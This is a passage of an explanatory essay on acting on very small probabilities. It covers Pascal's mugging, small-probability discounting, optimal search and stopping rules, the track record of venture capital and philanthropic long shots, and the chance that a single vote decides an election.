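Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he used this kind of adjustment to criticise donors who choose charities by explicit formulas. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky didn't directly mention the curse, but his remedy is similar. A donor who hears that a speculative project is a thousand times better than bednets, based on a few guesses, should mostly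 keep her earlier view of speculative projects in general.

The result depends heavily on the prior's shape. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes a true value of 100 practically impossible. Suppose instead that one project in 1,000 is worth 100 and the rest follow the old curve. The estimate of 100 with an error of 100 then adjusts to about 0.17, while the estimate of 10 with an error of 10 stays at about 0.10. The project with the vaguer estimate is now the better choice because that estimate leaves open the possibility that it is one of the rare great ones. People who back long shots disagree about whether a few projects are hugely better than the rest, and the formula can't resolve that disagreement.

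An analyst can sometimes estimate the prior from how widely the options' true values seem to vary. This approach is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar paper the following year. It works best with many comparable options whose results eventually become known, and few long shots meet those conditions.

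### Pascal's mugging

*My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates*, a reader's summary of Karnofsky's post, includes among its conclusions a defence of resisting "Pascal's mugging". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*.

A mugger demands Pascal's wallet but has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers to bring Pascal twice the money tomorrow if he hands it over. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the offer rises to ten times. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal still refuses. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he can just about imagine the mugger repaying 100, but he thinks 20,000 is much less likely.

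The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra happy days of life. He knows that Pascal maximises expected utility, values each extra happy day as much as the last and sets no limit on their total value. Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the powers are real, and a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will also use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the trade break even. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's p* is now 1 in 10^18. He hands over the wallet because his own estimate is a hundred times higher than that and he can find no mistake in the arithmetic.

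### Should the probability fall as the promise grows?

Pascal gives up his wallet because he names a probability for every possible promise before he hears the mugger's actual offer. Earlier, when the mugger offered money, Pascal lowered his estimate as the sum rose. He might keep his wallet if he also lowered his estimate as the number of promised happy days rose.

A promise of N days has an expected value of one day if its probability is 1/N. If the probability starts out tiny and falls at least as fast as 1/N, no promise will be worth the wallet. If it falls more slowly, so that a promise a hundred times larger is only ten times less likely, a large enough promise will be worth it. The reply therefore requires the probability to fall at least as fast as 1/N, however large the promise becomes.

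There is good reason to expect a mugger who promises more money to be less likely to pay, since few muggers have 20,000 livres and none has 20 billion. This is less clear when the mugger promises magic. A larger promise then counts against him only if liars are more likely than real magicians to make it. They may well be, but it is hard to see why they would be a trillion times as likely to make a promise a trillion times as large.

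Yudkowsky's original post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), explains why standard ways of assigning probabilities don't help. A mugger threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. That number is incomparably larger than a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, makes a hypothesis half as likely for each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. A short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the threat isn't nearly improbable enough to offset the number of victims.

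Yudkowsky considers assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses that need a lot of computing power. But that would also favor the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better-justified penalty. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should think there is at most about a 1/N chance that they are. The penalty then grows as fast as the number of lives at stake. It doesn't obviously apply to Bostrom's mugger, though, because he offers the happy days to Pascal himself rather than to other people. Yudkowsky also objected in 2013 that an agent who accepted the penalty would have to ignore overwhelming evidence. Even if the mugger tore open the sky and showed her the machine, making his story 10^100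 times more likely, a probability that started at 1 in 3^^^^3 would still be negligible.

Another reply is that the mugger is just as likely to kill the people whether or not she pays. One commenter on the post argued that the two possibilities cancel out, as they do for the pencil, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky argued that the possibilities would have to cancel exactly, because with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the slightest difference in probability outweighs everything else.

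In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint. He claims no magical powers, and appeals instead to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it. Doubting his honesty doesn't help much, because the size of the future doesn't depend on whether he is telling the truth. A better response is to ask why buying the pint should be more likely to improve the future than to harm it.

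### When expected utility has no value

An agent can face the same problem without meeting a mugger, because she can think of the hypotheses herself. Her expected utility is then a sum of infinitely many terms, which may not converge. If the nth hypothesis has probability 1/2^n and utility 1.5^n, the terms shrink and the sum is 3. If the utility is 3^n, the terms grow and the sum increases without limit.

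De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, shows that this happens to a broad class of agents. Such an agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits her evidence. These probabilities may shrink quickly, but each stays above a positive lower bound that a computer could calculate. Her utility function is computable and unbounded.

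The proof starts by numbering all computer programs and recording the largest output that any of the first n produces. This record exceeds every computable sequence infinitely often. Some hypotheses have utilities that large, while their probabilities can't shrink faster than the floor does. Infinitely many terms are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum can't converge. Under these assumptions, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

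This is worse than being vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. The expected utility of doing nothing is also undefined, so the agent can't calculate p* for any attempt or make even simple choices, such as between tea and coffee.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its surroundings repeatedly and cares only about what it perceives. De Blanc doubts that last assumption, which he compares to caring about one's perception of one's family rather than the family itself. The simplest way to escape the result is to give the agent a bounded utility function. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, have a utility function that no computer could calculate, or care about something other than its perceptions, though this last change doesn't guarantee convergence.

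Someone who thinks that probability should fall as the promised payoff rises in effect rejects the floor. Her probabilities would have to shrink as fast as the largest payoffs grow, which is faster than any computable function. Assigning a low enough probability to one mugger's promise is easier than writing down a prior that does the same for every hypothesis.

### Rounding down what the evidence can't measure

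A blunter solution is small-probability discounting, which rounds tiny chances down to zero. In Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Hayley Clatterbuck argues that poor evidence can justify this. Her argument doesn't cover chances we know exactly, as in a fair lottery, so rounding those down needs a different defence.

She compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres. Repeated measurements may show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but they can't distinguish 10.4 from 10.6. Evidence about most remote possibilities is similarly coarse, and might show only that a probability is between 0 and 1 in 900 million. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls such probabilities amorphous. Someone about to hand a dollar to a mugger who promises a billion might wonder whether a second mugger will come along and promise two billion. Her best choice depends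 on how the two tiny probabilities compare, and she can't work that out from anything she knows.

Clatterbuck concludes that an agent may sometimes treat such small probabilities as zero. The quality of the evidence then sets the threshold for doing so, which makes it less arbitrary than a fixed number. The principles of rational choice stay the same below the threshold, but the agent doesn't know enough to follow them.

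A chance can be too small to measure without being zero. A ruler marked in centimetres can't measure the thickness of a sheet of paper, but a thousand sheets make a thick stack, and a huge prize multiplies a tiny probability in the same way. If the evidence allows anything from 0 to 1 in 900 million, it doesn't favour 0 over the other values, and an agent who treats them all as equally likely should use the average, 1 in 1.8 billion. She still has to choose a number even though she doesn't know the true chance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), discussing the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

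Clatterbuck acknowledges the difficulty and discusses a case from Richard Yetter Chappell and Petra Kosonen in which an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. People can build a billion missiles, each with an independent one in a billion chance of deflecting it. Anyone who ignores chances below 1 in 100 million will build none, although together the missiles would have a 63% chance of success. Clatterbuck thinks that even if each missile's chance were uncertain and might be zero, people would have strong reasons to act on a higher figure, because losing the Earth is much worse than wasting a missile. She also notes that her argument might permit rounding down to zero every time if an agent always gives some credence to a model on which the event is impossible.

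Rounding a small chance down to zero is more attractive when the attempt could also backfire. A missile might have a one in a billion chance of saving the Earth from an asteroid, and perhaps a one in five billion chance of falling into the hands of a terrorist who wants the asteroid to hit. If the agent can't tell which chance is greater, she has no reason to think that building the missile helps. But then she is ignoring the chances because they may cancel out, and she could reason the same way if both were around 10%. Poor evidence is therefore a good reason to ignore a difference we can't detect, but a much weaker reason to ignore a small chance of success when nothing comparable counts against the attempt.

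Kaczmarek argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* that an agent may ignore an outcome that is possible only on models she hardly believes, however large the prize. He compares a man who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Either offer costs pocket change, and he stipulates that their expected values are equal. He would accept the warlord's offer but ignore the magician's. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our understanding of the weather, whereas the magic could work only if our best picture of the world were badly wrong.

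This matches most people's reactions, and it stops a mugger from winning by raising his offer. But it also lets an agent ignore the possibility that the accepted picture is wrong, which is why Kelvin's estimate was off by billions of years. Positronium research is a harder case than either of Kaczmarek's, because it requires an unlikely kind of universe but no magic. Whether the donor may ignore it depends on how much credence that kind of universe deserves, which she can't work out by counting past attempts.

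## How many long shots should an agent try, and when should it stop?

People can repeat many long shots, although nobody can run positronium research a thousand times to see how often it works. A lottery player can buy another ticket, and a foundation whose grant fails can make another. The agent then has to decide how many attempts to make and how much failure to accept before giving up.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is about 63% after 1/p attempts and about 95% after 3/p. A million attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance, produce one success on average, but some runs produce two or three and 37% produce none. An agent needs about 693,000 such attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

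Few agents can afford enough long shots to make a success likely. A health agency whose programmes each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving two million people might fund 50 of them before its money ran out, and it would still have a 99.5% chance of saving nobody. If the agency is risk-neutral about lives, this is no reason to stop, since 50 programmes have 50 times the expected value of one. But it can't defend the policy by promising that it will eventually succeed.

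### How many attempts at one prize?

A risk-neutral agent who benefits from every additional success should make as many worthwhile attempts as she can. If she can use only one success, each extra attempt is worth less than the one before, because it matters only when all the others fail.

Suppose a vaccine would be worth $10 billion, and each candidate costs $20 million to develop and has a 1% chance of working. The break-even probability p* for a single candidate is 0.2%. A laboratory that must start all its candidates at once should start 161 of them, which gives it an 80% chance of a vaccine. One more would matter only in the 20% of cases where the first 161 all failed, so it would add slightly less in expected value than the $20 million it costs. In general, if the chance of success is five times p*, it is worth adding attempts until the chance that they all fail falls to about a fifth.

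The laboratory does better if it can develop candidates one at a time and stop at the first success. It will then need 100 candidates on average, at a cost of $2 billion, so the plan is worth $8 billion, compared with $4.8 billion for starting 161 at once. However, a hundred trials in a row could take a century.

These sums assume that the candidates fail independently. Suppose instead that a thousand candidates all rely on the same untested theory, which has a 10% chance of being right, and that each works 10% of the time if it is. Each candidate still has a 1% chance, and the thousand bring ten successes on average. But 90% of the time they all fail, whereas a thousand independent candidates would almost never all fail. A hundred candidates based on separate theories would give the laboratory a better chance of finding at least one vaccine, 18% rather than 10%, even if each had only a 0.2%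 chance of working.

### What failure teaches

When attempts share a cause of failure, each failure is also evidence about the next attempt. Suppose a goal has a 10% chance of being feasible, and each attempt works 5% of the time if it is. The first attempt has a 0.5% chance. If it fails, the agent should become slightly less confident that the goal is feasible, because failure was certain if the goal was impossible and only 95% likely if it wasn't. After n failures, Bayes' theorem gives

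P(feasible) = (0.1 × 0.95^n) / (0.1 × 0.95^n + 0.9)

The table follows this agent through a run of failures. The last column is for someone whose attempts each have an independent 0.5% chance.

| Attempts | Chance the goal is feasible, if all have failed | Chance the next attempt works | Chance of a success within that many attempts | Same, for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
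| 10 | 6.2% | 0.31% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.85% | 0.04% | 9.2% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.003% | 9.9% | 39% |
| 600 | effectively zero | effectively zero | just under 10% | 95% |

However many attempts she makes, her total chance of success can't exceed 10%, because 90% of the time there is nothing to find.

If each attempt costs her $1,000 and success is worth $1 million, p* is 0.1% and the first attempt is well worth its cost. She should stop after 34 failures, when the next attempt's chance of success first falls below 0.1%. She can't recover the $34,000 she has spent, so it shouldn't affect the decision. If the goal was feasible, she had a 17% chance of failing all 34 times and giving up by mistake.

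Someone whose attempts each have an independent 0.5% chance of success should keep trying as long as she has the means, because her 35th attempt is as good as her first. A gambler who has found a lottery with favourable odds therefore has a better reason to persist than an inventor whose machine may be impossible, though most people would probably guess the opposite.

An agent learns much less from failure when success would be rare even for a feasible goal. If each attempt at a feasible goal worked only 0.1% of the time, 50 failures would lower the chance that the goal was feasible from 10% to 9.6%. An agent attempting something very difficult can therefore fail for a long time without learning much about whether it is possible.

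### Which option to try first

An agent often has several options and must choose the order in which to try them. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher he calls Pandora. She has a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and its own fee for opening it. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best prize.

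Consider a box that contains a prize B with probability p and is otherwise empty, and that costs c to open. If Pandora already holds a prize worth z, opening the box improves her position by B − z with probability p. She is indifferent when p × (B − z) equals c, which gives

z = B − c/p

Weitzman calls z the box's reservation price. Pandora should open boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop once she holds a prize worth more than the reservation price of every box still closed. If she had an endless supply of identical boxes, she would open 1/p of them on average before finding a prize, so the reservation price, B − c/p, is the value of the prize minus the average cost of finding it.

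Suppose one option pays 100 with a probability of 0.5, a long shot pays 1,000 with a probability of 0.02, and each costs 10 to try. On its own, the likelier option is worth 40 and the long shot is worth 10. But the searcher should try the long shot first, because its reservation price is 1,000 − 10/0.02, or 500, while the likelier option's is 100 − 10/0.5, or 80.

If she starts with the long shot, she pays 10 for a 2% chance of winning 1,000. If she wins, she stops. Otherwise, she tries the likelier option, which is worth 40. This plan is worth −10 + 20 + 0.98 × 40, or 49.2. If she starts with the likelier option, she will want to try the long shot next whatever happens, because even with 100 in hand, a 2% chance of gaining another 900 is worth more than the fee of 10. She therefore always pays both fees, and this plan is worth 49.0. Starting with the long shot is worth 0.2 more because it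 saves her a fee of 10 in the 2% of cases where the long shot succeeds.

Weitzman's own example is a firm with two technologies to research. One would save it either 55 or 100. The other has a 0.2 probability of saving it 240 and otherwise saves nothing, and it costs more and takes longer to develop. The firm should still research the riskier technology first, which gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the safer one. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), the riskier box goes first in such cases because opening it tells the searcher more about what to do next. In the first example, she tries the likelier option only if the long shot fails, but if she started with the likelier option, she would try the long shot whatever the result. For the firm, the first result matters in either order, since it would go on to the riskier technology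 if the safer one saved 55 but stop if it saved 100.

Trying options in the right order gains less than 1% in both examples, so Weitzman's rule is a weak reason to favor long shots. The rule also doesn't make an option worth trying if it wasn't already. When a risk-neutral agent's chance of success p is below p*, c/p is larger than B, so the reservation price is negative.

The rule has other limits. If the searcher can make only one attempt, she should choose the likelier option in the first example, which is worth 40 to her, compared with 10 for the long shot. If every option offers the same prize, as when people search several places for one lost object, ranking by B − c/p means starting where the chance of success per dollar is highest, so the long shot no longer comes first. Weitzman notes that risk aversion or a deadline would also favor safer options.

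He also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. If it did, it might be worth starting with a poor option to learn about the rest. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation prices still give the best order under a large class of rules for learning during the search. The reservation-price rule can fail when the searcher may take a box without looking inside, as an employer might hire someone without an interview. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, finds that both the best order and the best stopping point may then change.

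### When one success leads to more

In Pandora's problem, the agent takes one prize and stops searching. In other cases, a first success shows that an approach works, and the agent can keep using it. The prospect of using it again gives the agent a reason to keep trying, even when the next attempt would not be worth making on its own.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study this question with a model named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. An agent divides her time between a safe machine that pays s a year and a risky machine that may be good or bad. A good machine pays at random times, averaging λ payments and a total of g a year. A bad one never pays. The longer the risky machine goes without paying, the less confident the agent becomes that it is good, but the first payment proves that it is.

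An agent who cared only about immediate income would use the risky machine while the chance that it was good exceeded s/g. An agent who looks ahead should continue until that chance falls to

μs / [(μ + 1)(g − s) + μs]

where μ is the annual interest rate divided by λ.

Suppose an oil company earns $1 million a year from an old field. A new site may be barren, but if it is good, it yields a $20 million find every two years on average, or $10 million a year. The short-sighted cutoff is 10%. At an interest rate of 5%, μ is 0.1 and the far-sighted cutoff is 1%.

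At that point, the company expects only $100,000 a year from the new site, so it gives up $900,000 a year to keep drilling there. In return, it has a 0.5% chance each year of making a first find. That find would raise its income by $9 million a year from then on, which is worth $180 million at 5% interest. 0.5% of $180 million is $900,000, the same amount the company gives up each year.

A company that began with a 10% chance that the site was good would drill for about 4.8 years without a find before leaving. If the site was good, there was a 9% chance that the company would find nothing in that time and leave. Keller and colleagues point out that agents following the best policy still sometimes abandon the better option, though less often when they are patient. At an interest rate of 50%, the company would leave once the chance that the site was good had fallen to about 5%.

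A group of selfish agents can abandon a long shot much too early, even when each has calculated correctly. If ten companies drilled similar sites and shared everything, including the costs, they should continue until the chance fell to about 1 in 910. But if each looks after its own interests, it would rather let the others pay for the drilling and learn from their results. In the equilibrium where all ten behave alike, they give up at 1%, just as a lone company would.

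### When there is only one chance

The patient with six months to live can't learn from failure, because the operation will either give her twenty years or kill her. Her p* of 2.5% assumes that she must have the operation now or not at all. If she can also have it later, she can refuse today and still try it before the six months are up.

Suppose the chance is 3%. Operating today gives her an average of 7.2 months, which is better than six. But if the chance would still be 3% after six months, she could wait and have those six months too. She would have a reason to hurry only if waiting made her too weak. Twenty years is 240 months, so she should wait another month as long as that lowers the chance of success by less than 1/240, or about 0.4 percentage points. If a new technique would raise the chance to 5% in three months, waiting for it would be worth 15 months to her, and p* for operating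 today would rise from 2.5% to 6.25%.

Someone who can't predict future opportunities needs a standard for accepting one. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market* (Heckman, 2021) describes a job seeker who compares each offer with the value of continuing to search and accepts the first one above a fixed level.

Suppose an engineer has enough savings to fund one start-up. Each year she has a new idea, whose chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1%, and each year there is a 10% risk that she will lose the savings before the next idea comes. She should wait for an idea with at least a 0.63% chance. This gives her a 0.70% chance of eventually succeeding, compared with 0.50% if she takes the first idea. If the annual risk of losing the savings were 50%, she should accept any idea with a chance above 0.27%.

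A foundation faces a similar choice because money it spends on one grant can't go to a better one later. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, treats this as the question of how good a grant must be to merit a recommendation.

An agent may also be able to buy information before committing. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is −$10, so a risk-neutral investor should refuse. Suppose she can first run a test that has a 10% chance of a good result. After a good result, the project has a 10% chance of success, and after a bad one it can't succeed. The project is then worth $1,000 − $110, or $890, after a good result, so she should pay up to $89 for the test. The test doesn't change her overall 1% chance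 of winning the $10,000, but 90% of the time it saves her from spending the $110.

### Did the average long shot pay?

Investors who backed many long shots lost money on most of them. They have usually still made some profit overall, but not reliably more than they would have made from ordinary shares.

In *The return to independent invention*, Åstebro (2003) examined 1,091 inventions. Only 7% to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, so only about 3% of the inventions in the sample earned their money back. Six, or about 1 in 180 of the sample, returned more than 1,400%.

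Someone who had invested in all of them would have earned an average of 11.4% a year before tax. This was more than a risk-free investment would have returned, but less than the long-run returns on high-risk securities and early-stage venture capital funds. The average is imprecise, because another sample of the same size could easily have contained three spectacular successes, or ten. Åstebro also found that some kinds of invention did significantly better than others and could have been identified in advance, so a selective investor might have beaten the average.

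Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, have a similar record. Kerr and colleagues looked at American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, and the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the total gross return. Many companies' final prices were not recorded, so the researchers had to guess their value, but a wide range of guesses gave similar results. In a blog post, *The Markets Are Great... but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much*, the investor Levine (2019) cites data from the firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Almost two thirds lost money, and about 4% returned more than ten times the amount invested.

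Investors can't avoid failures by picking only winners. One large, successful firm gave Kerr and colleagues the scores its partners had assigned to each company when they first invested. The scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns. Such a firm has to make many investments. If each has a 6% chance of a large success, 50 independent investments would give the firm a 95% chance of at least one. A single success can pay for many failures. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and by 2005 the stake was worth 320 times as much.

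Spreading money over many companies makes a profit much more likely. The median fund from 2017 in Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* was worth 1.89 times what its investors had put in, though that figure includes shares the fund still holds.

But those investors could have bought ordinary shares instead. *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary* (Sample, Carneal and Slotsky, 2026) compares American venture funds with buying and selling a share index on the same dates that the funds took in and paid out money. Over the 25 years to the end of 2025, venture funds returned 8.1% a year after fees, while the S&P 500 would have returned 9.9%. Over the last 20 of those years, the funds returned 12.9% a year, against 11.3% for the index. The longer period includes the years after the dot-com crash, so the result depends heavily on the start date. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index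 beat the funds over both periods.

Venture funds also carry more risk than the market. Brown, Lundblad and Volckmann (2025), in *Risk-Adjusted Performance of Private Funds*, estimate that when the market moves by 1%, North American venture funds tend to move by between 1.45% and 2.33%, depending on which of three methods is used. After adjusting for this, they find that the North American funds have not reliably beaten the market, although venture funds elsewhere have. The strong response to the market also means that start-ups tend to fail together, so 50 investments are less safe than the calculation for independent attempts suggests.

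Founders can't spread their bets as a fund can. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied what venture-backed founders had earned over about 20 years. In the published version, the average was $5.8 million in cash when the company was sold or went public, but almost three quarters of founders received nothing. In an earlier version, where the average was $4.4 million, they considered founders somewhat more risk-averse than an agent with logarithmic utility. Such founders would have been better off in a salaried job if they had less than $0.7 million of their own, even though the long shot had an excellent expected value.

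All of these figures describe ventures that somebody had already judged worth pursuing, so they are weak evidence about an idea that every investor has turned down. The chances of success were also a few per cent, or one in a few hundred at worst. Compiling a similar record for one-in-a-million ventures would require following many millions of them.

Philanthropists have borrowed the venture capital model. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) said that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. The foundation suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. In a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky imagined ten big bets, of which nine fail and one does well enough to justify them all. To justify all ten,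 the one success must do more good than ten grants of the same size to a reliable charity.

The 90% is the failure rate the foundation was willing to accept, and the nine in ten is an illustration; neither was measured. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposed a study of how often the grants succeed and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

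Such a study would need a lot of grants. If a tenth of them succeed, there is a 35% chance that ten in a row all fail, so a foundation with a sound policy could easily look like one that wastes its money. The study would also have to measure how much good each success did, which is harder than counting successes. An investor can compare a start-up's sale price with what she paid for it, but a foundation that helps to change a law has to estimate both what the change is worth and whether it would have happened without the grant.

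## Is a vote worth casting if it will almost certainly change nothing?

A voter also has to consider that her candidate may well win without her vote. But elections are frequent and officials publish the margins, so researchers can estimate the effect of one vote far better than the effect of most other long shots.

Suppose a voter's candidate has a 50% chance of winning without her vote and a 50.00001% chance with it. His victory is not a long shot, but her vote has only a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, which is called her pivotal probability. If she votes, she gives up an hour of television whoever wins, in exchange for that small increase in the chance of the better result.

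As in Tarsney's two cases, the shift adds the same expected utility whether it starts from 50% or from zero, but people may weigh the two differently. If we extend Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve to such odds, a rise from zero to 1 in 10 million counts for about 540 times its size, while an equal rise from 50% counts for only about half its size. So someone might buy a lottery ticket but think it pointless to vote, even if each had the same chance of bringing about an outcome she values equally.

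### The calculus of voting

Anthony Downs proposed in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that a rational citizen weighs the cost of voting against what she stands to gain multiplied by the chance that her vote matters. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added another term in 1968. In their version, she should vote if

pB + D > C

Here p is her pivotal probability and B is how much better off she would be if her side won. C is the cost of voting, including the time it takes. D is whatever she gets from voting regardless of the result, such as the satisfaction of doing her duty or standing up for her party. Her break-even probability is therefore

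p* = (C − D) / B

If voting costs her $20 and gives her no satisfaction, and her side's victory would be worth $100 to her, she needs at least a 1 in 5 chance of deciding the result (p*), so she should vote only if hardly anyone else does. Even if victory were worth $20,000 to her, she would need a 1 in 1,000 chance, and no voter in a national election has a chance that high. Yet more than 100 million Americans vote for president.

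Riker and Ordeshook answer that D is large for many people. If a voter's D is at least as large as her C, p* is zero or below and she should vote even if her candidate is certain to lose. But then she isn't really acting on a negligible chance, and neither is the lottery buyer who pays for a week of daydreams.

D makes the model hard to test because it can explain any level of turnout after the fact. We can always attribute high turnout to a strong sense of duty and low turnout to a weak one. The model's prediction about p is more testable. The chance of deciding the result can change someone's decision only if C exceeds D by less than pB. When pB is a fraction of a cent, almost nobody is that close to indifference, so selfish voters should ignore how close the race is.

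### How likely is one vote to decide the result?

The simplest model of a voter's influence treats everyone else's vote as a coin toss. If a million other people each have a 50% chance of voting for her candidate, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 1,250. Her vote would break the tie, but her candidate would have won half of the ties anyway, so she raises his chance of winning by about 1 in 2,500.

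That figure is far too high for a real election, but a tiny change to the model's assumptions makes it far too low. If each of the other voters has a 51% chance of voting for her candidate, her pivotal probability falls below 1 in 10^90. The result of a million independent coin tosses is almost always very close to the average, so the model in effect assumes that the margin can be predicted to within a few tenths of a percentage point, which no pollster can do. Voters also respond to the same news, so their choices aren't independent, and errors in a forecast don't average out as the electorate grows.

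A better method starts with a forecast and allows for error in it. Under this method, p is about g/n, where n is the number of voters and g is the forecast's probability density at a margin of zero, with the margin measured as a share of all votes. The table compares the two models for a million voters, assuming the forecast margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

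| Expected result | Coin-toss model | Forecast with a 6-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 50.1–49.9 | 1 in 18,500 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 51–49 | less than 1 in 10^90 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 60–40 | less than 1 in 10^8,000 | 1 in 39 million |

*Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) uses forecasting models to estimate the chance that a single vote decides an election, even if that has never happened. This is possible because close elections are evidence of how likely a tie is. If 2% of comparable elections end with a margin of 1,000 votes or fewer in either direction, those results are spread over 2,001 possible margins, so each margin, including a tie, has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. An inventor whose machine has never worked usually has no such record of near misses.

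Andrew Gelman's blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) presents Toby Ord's short proof that the chance of one vote deciding a contested race can't be extremely small. Ord assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. The peak can't be on both sides of a tie, so on at least one side, results become less likely the further they are from a tie. A tie must therefore be at least as likely as the average result on that side. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning among a million voters, that 10% covers about 500,000 possible results, so a tie has a chance of at least 1 in 5 million. One vote shifts the odds by at least half that, or 1 in 10 million. The coin-toss model also has a single peak, but at 51% it implies that the underdog has essentially no chance, which is rarely sensible to believe about a race that close.

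The chance that one vote decides an American presidential election takes an extra step to calculate, because each state awards electoral votes and a candidate needs 270 to win. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be critical to victory by the chance that its vote would be tied if it were critical. The forecaster pakremp, who repeated the calculation for 2016, explains that a state is critical when neither candidate has 270 electoral votes without it. If a state has a 2% chance of being critical, and a 1 in 200,000 chance of a tie if it is, a voter there has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election.

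A week before the 2008 election, Gelman and colleagues estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, but less than 1 in 100 billion in the District of Columbia, which nearly always votes heavily for the Democrat. About 131 million people voted, so the average chance was roughly two divided by the number of voters.

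Recounts and court challenges do not necessarily reduce the chance that a single vote changes the result of a large election, though a common objection is that one vote could never be decisive because they would settle any result that close. Suppose lawyers contest every result within 1,000 votes, and a candidate's chance of prevailing rises evenly from zero when he is 1,000 votes behind to certainty when he is 1,000 ahead. An extra vote then adds only 1 in 2,000 to his chance in a contested election. But the election is about 2,000 times as likely to fall in that range as to land on one exact margin, so the two effects cancel.

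### Voting for other people's sake

If a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, casting it to get a $300 tax cut is worth three thousandths of a cent. Replying to a critic in Salon's *Voting* (2008), Gelman agrees that voting for a gain that small is irrational, but argues that voting to help the whole country need not be. Aaron Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan had explained why in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). As the electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides the result falls roughly in proportion, but the number of people who benefit rises at about the same rate.

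The next table uses the same forecast as before, with an expected result of 51–49. It assumes that everyone votes and that the better candidate would be worth $100 to each person.

| Voters | Chance of deciding | Expected benefit to everyone | Expected benefit to the voter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 | $630 | 6 cents |
| 1 million | 1 in 160,000 | $630 | 0.06 cents |
| 100 million | 1 in 16 million | $630 | 0.0006 cents |

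If the better candidate's victory in the 2008 election was worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the total benefit was $30 billion, and a vote was worth $500 on average, $3,000 in New Mexico and less than 30 cents in the District of Columbia. Ord's rule of thumb is that when p is about 1/n, voting does more good than harm if the average citizen would gain more from the better candidate's victory than the voter loses by voting.

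Voting can be worth it even for someone who cares much less about strangers than about herself. Assuming a vote cost her $20, the average American in 2008 should have voted if she cared about a stranger's dollar at least 4% as much as her own. In New Mexico, 0.7% would have been enough.

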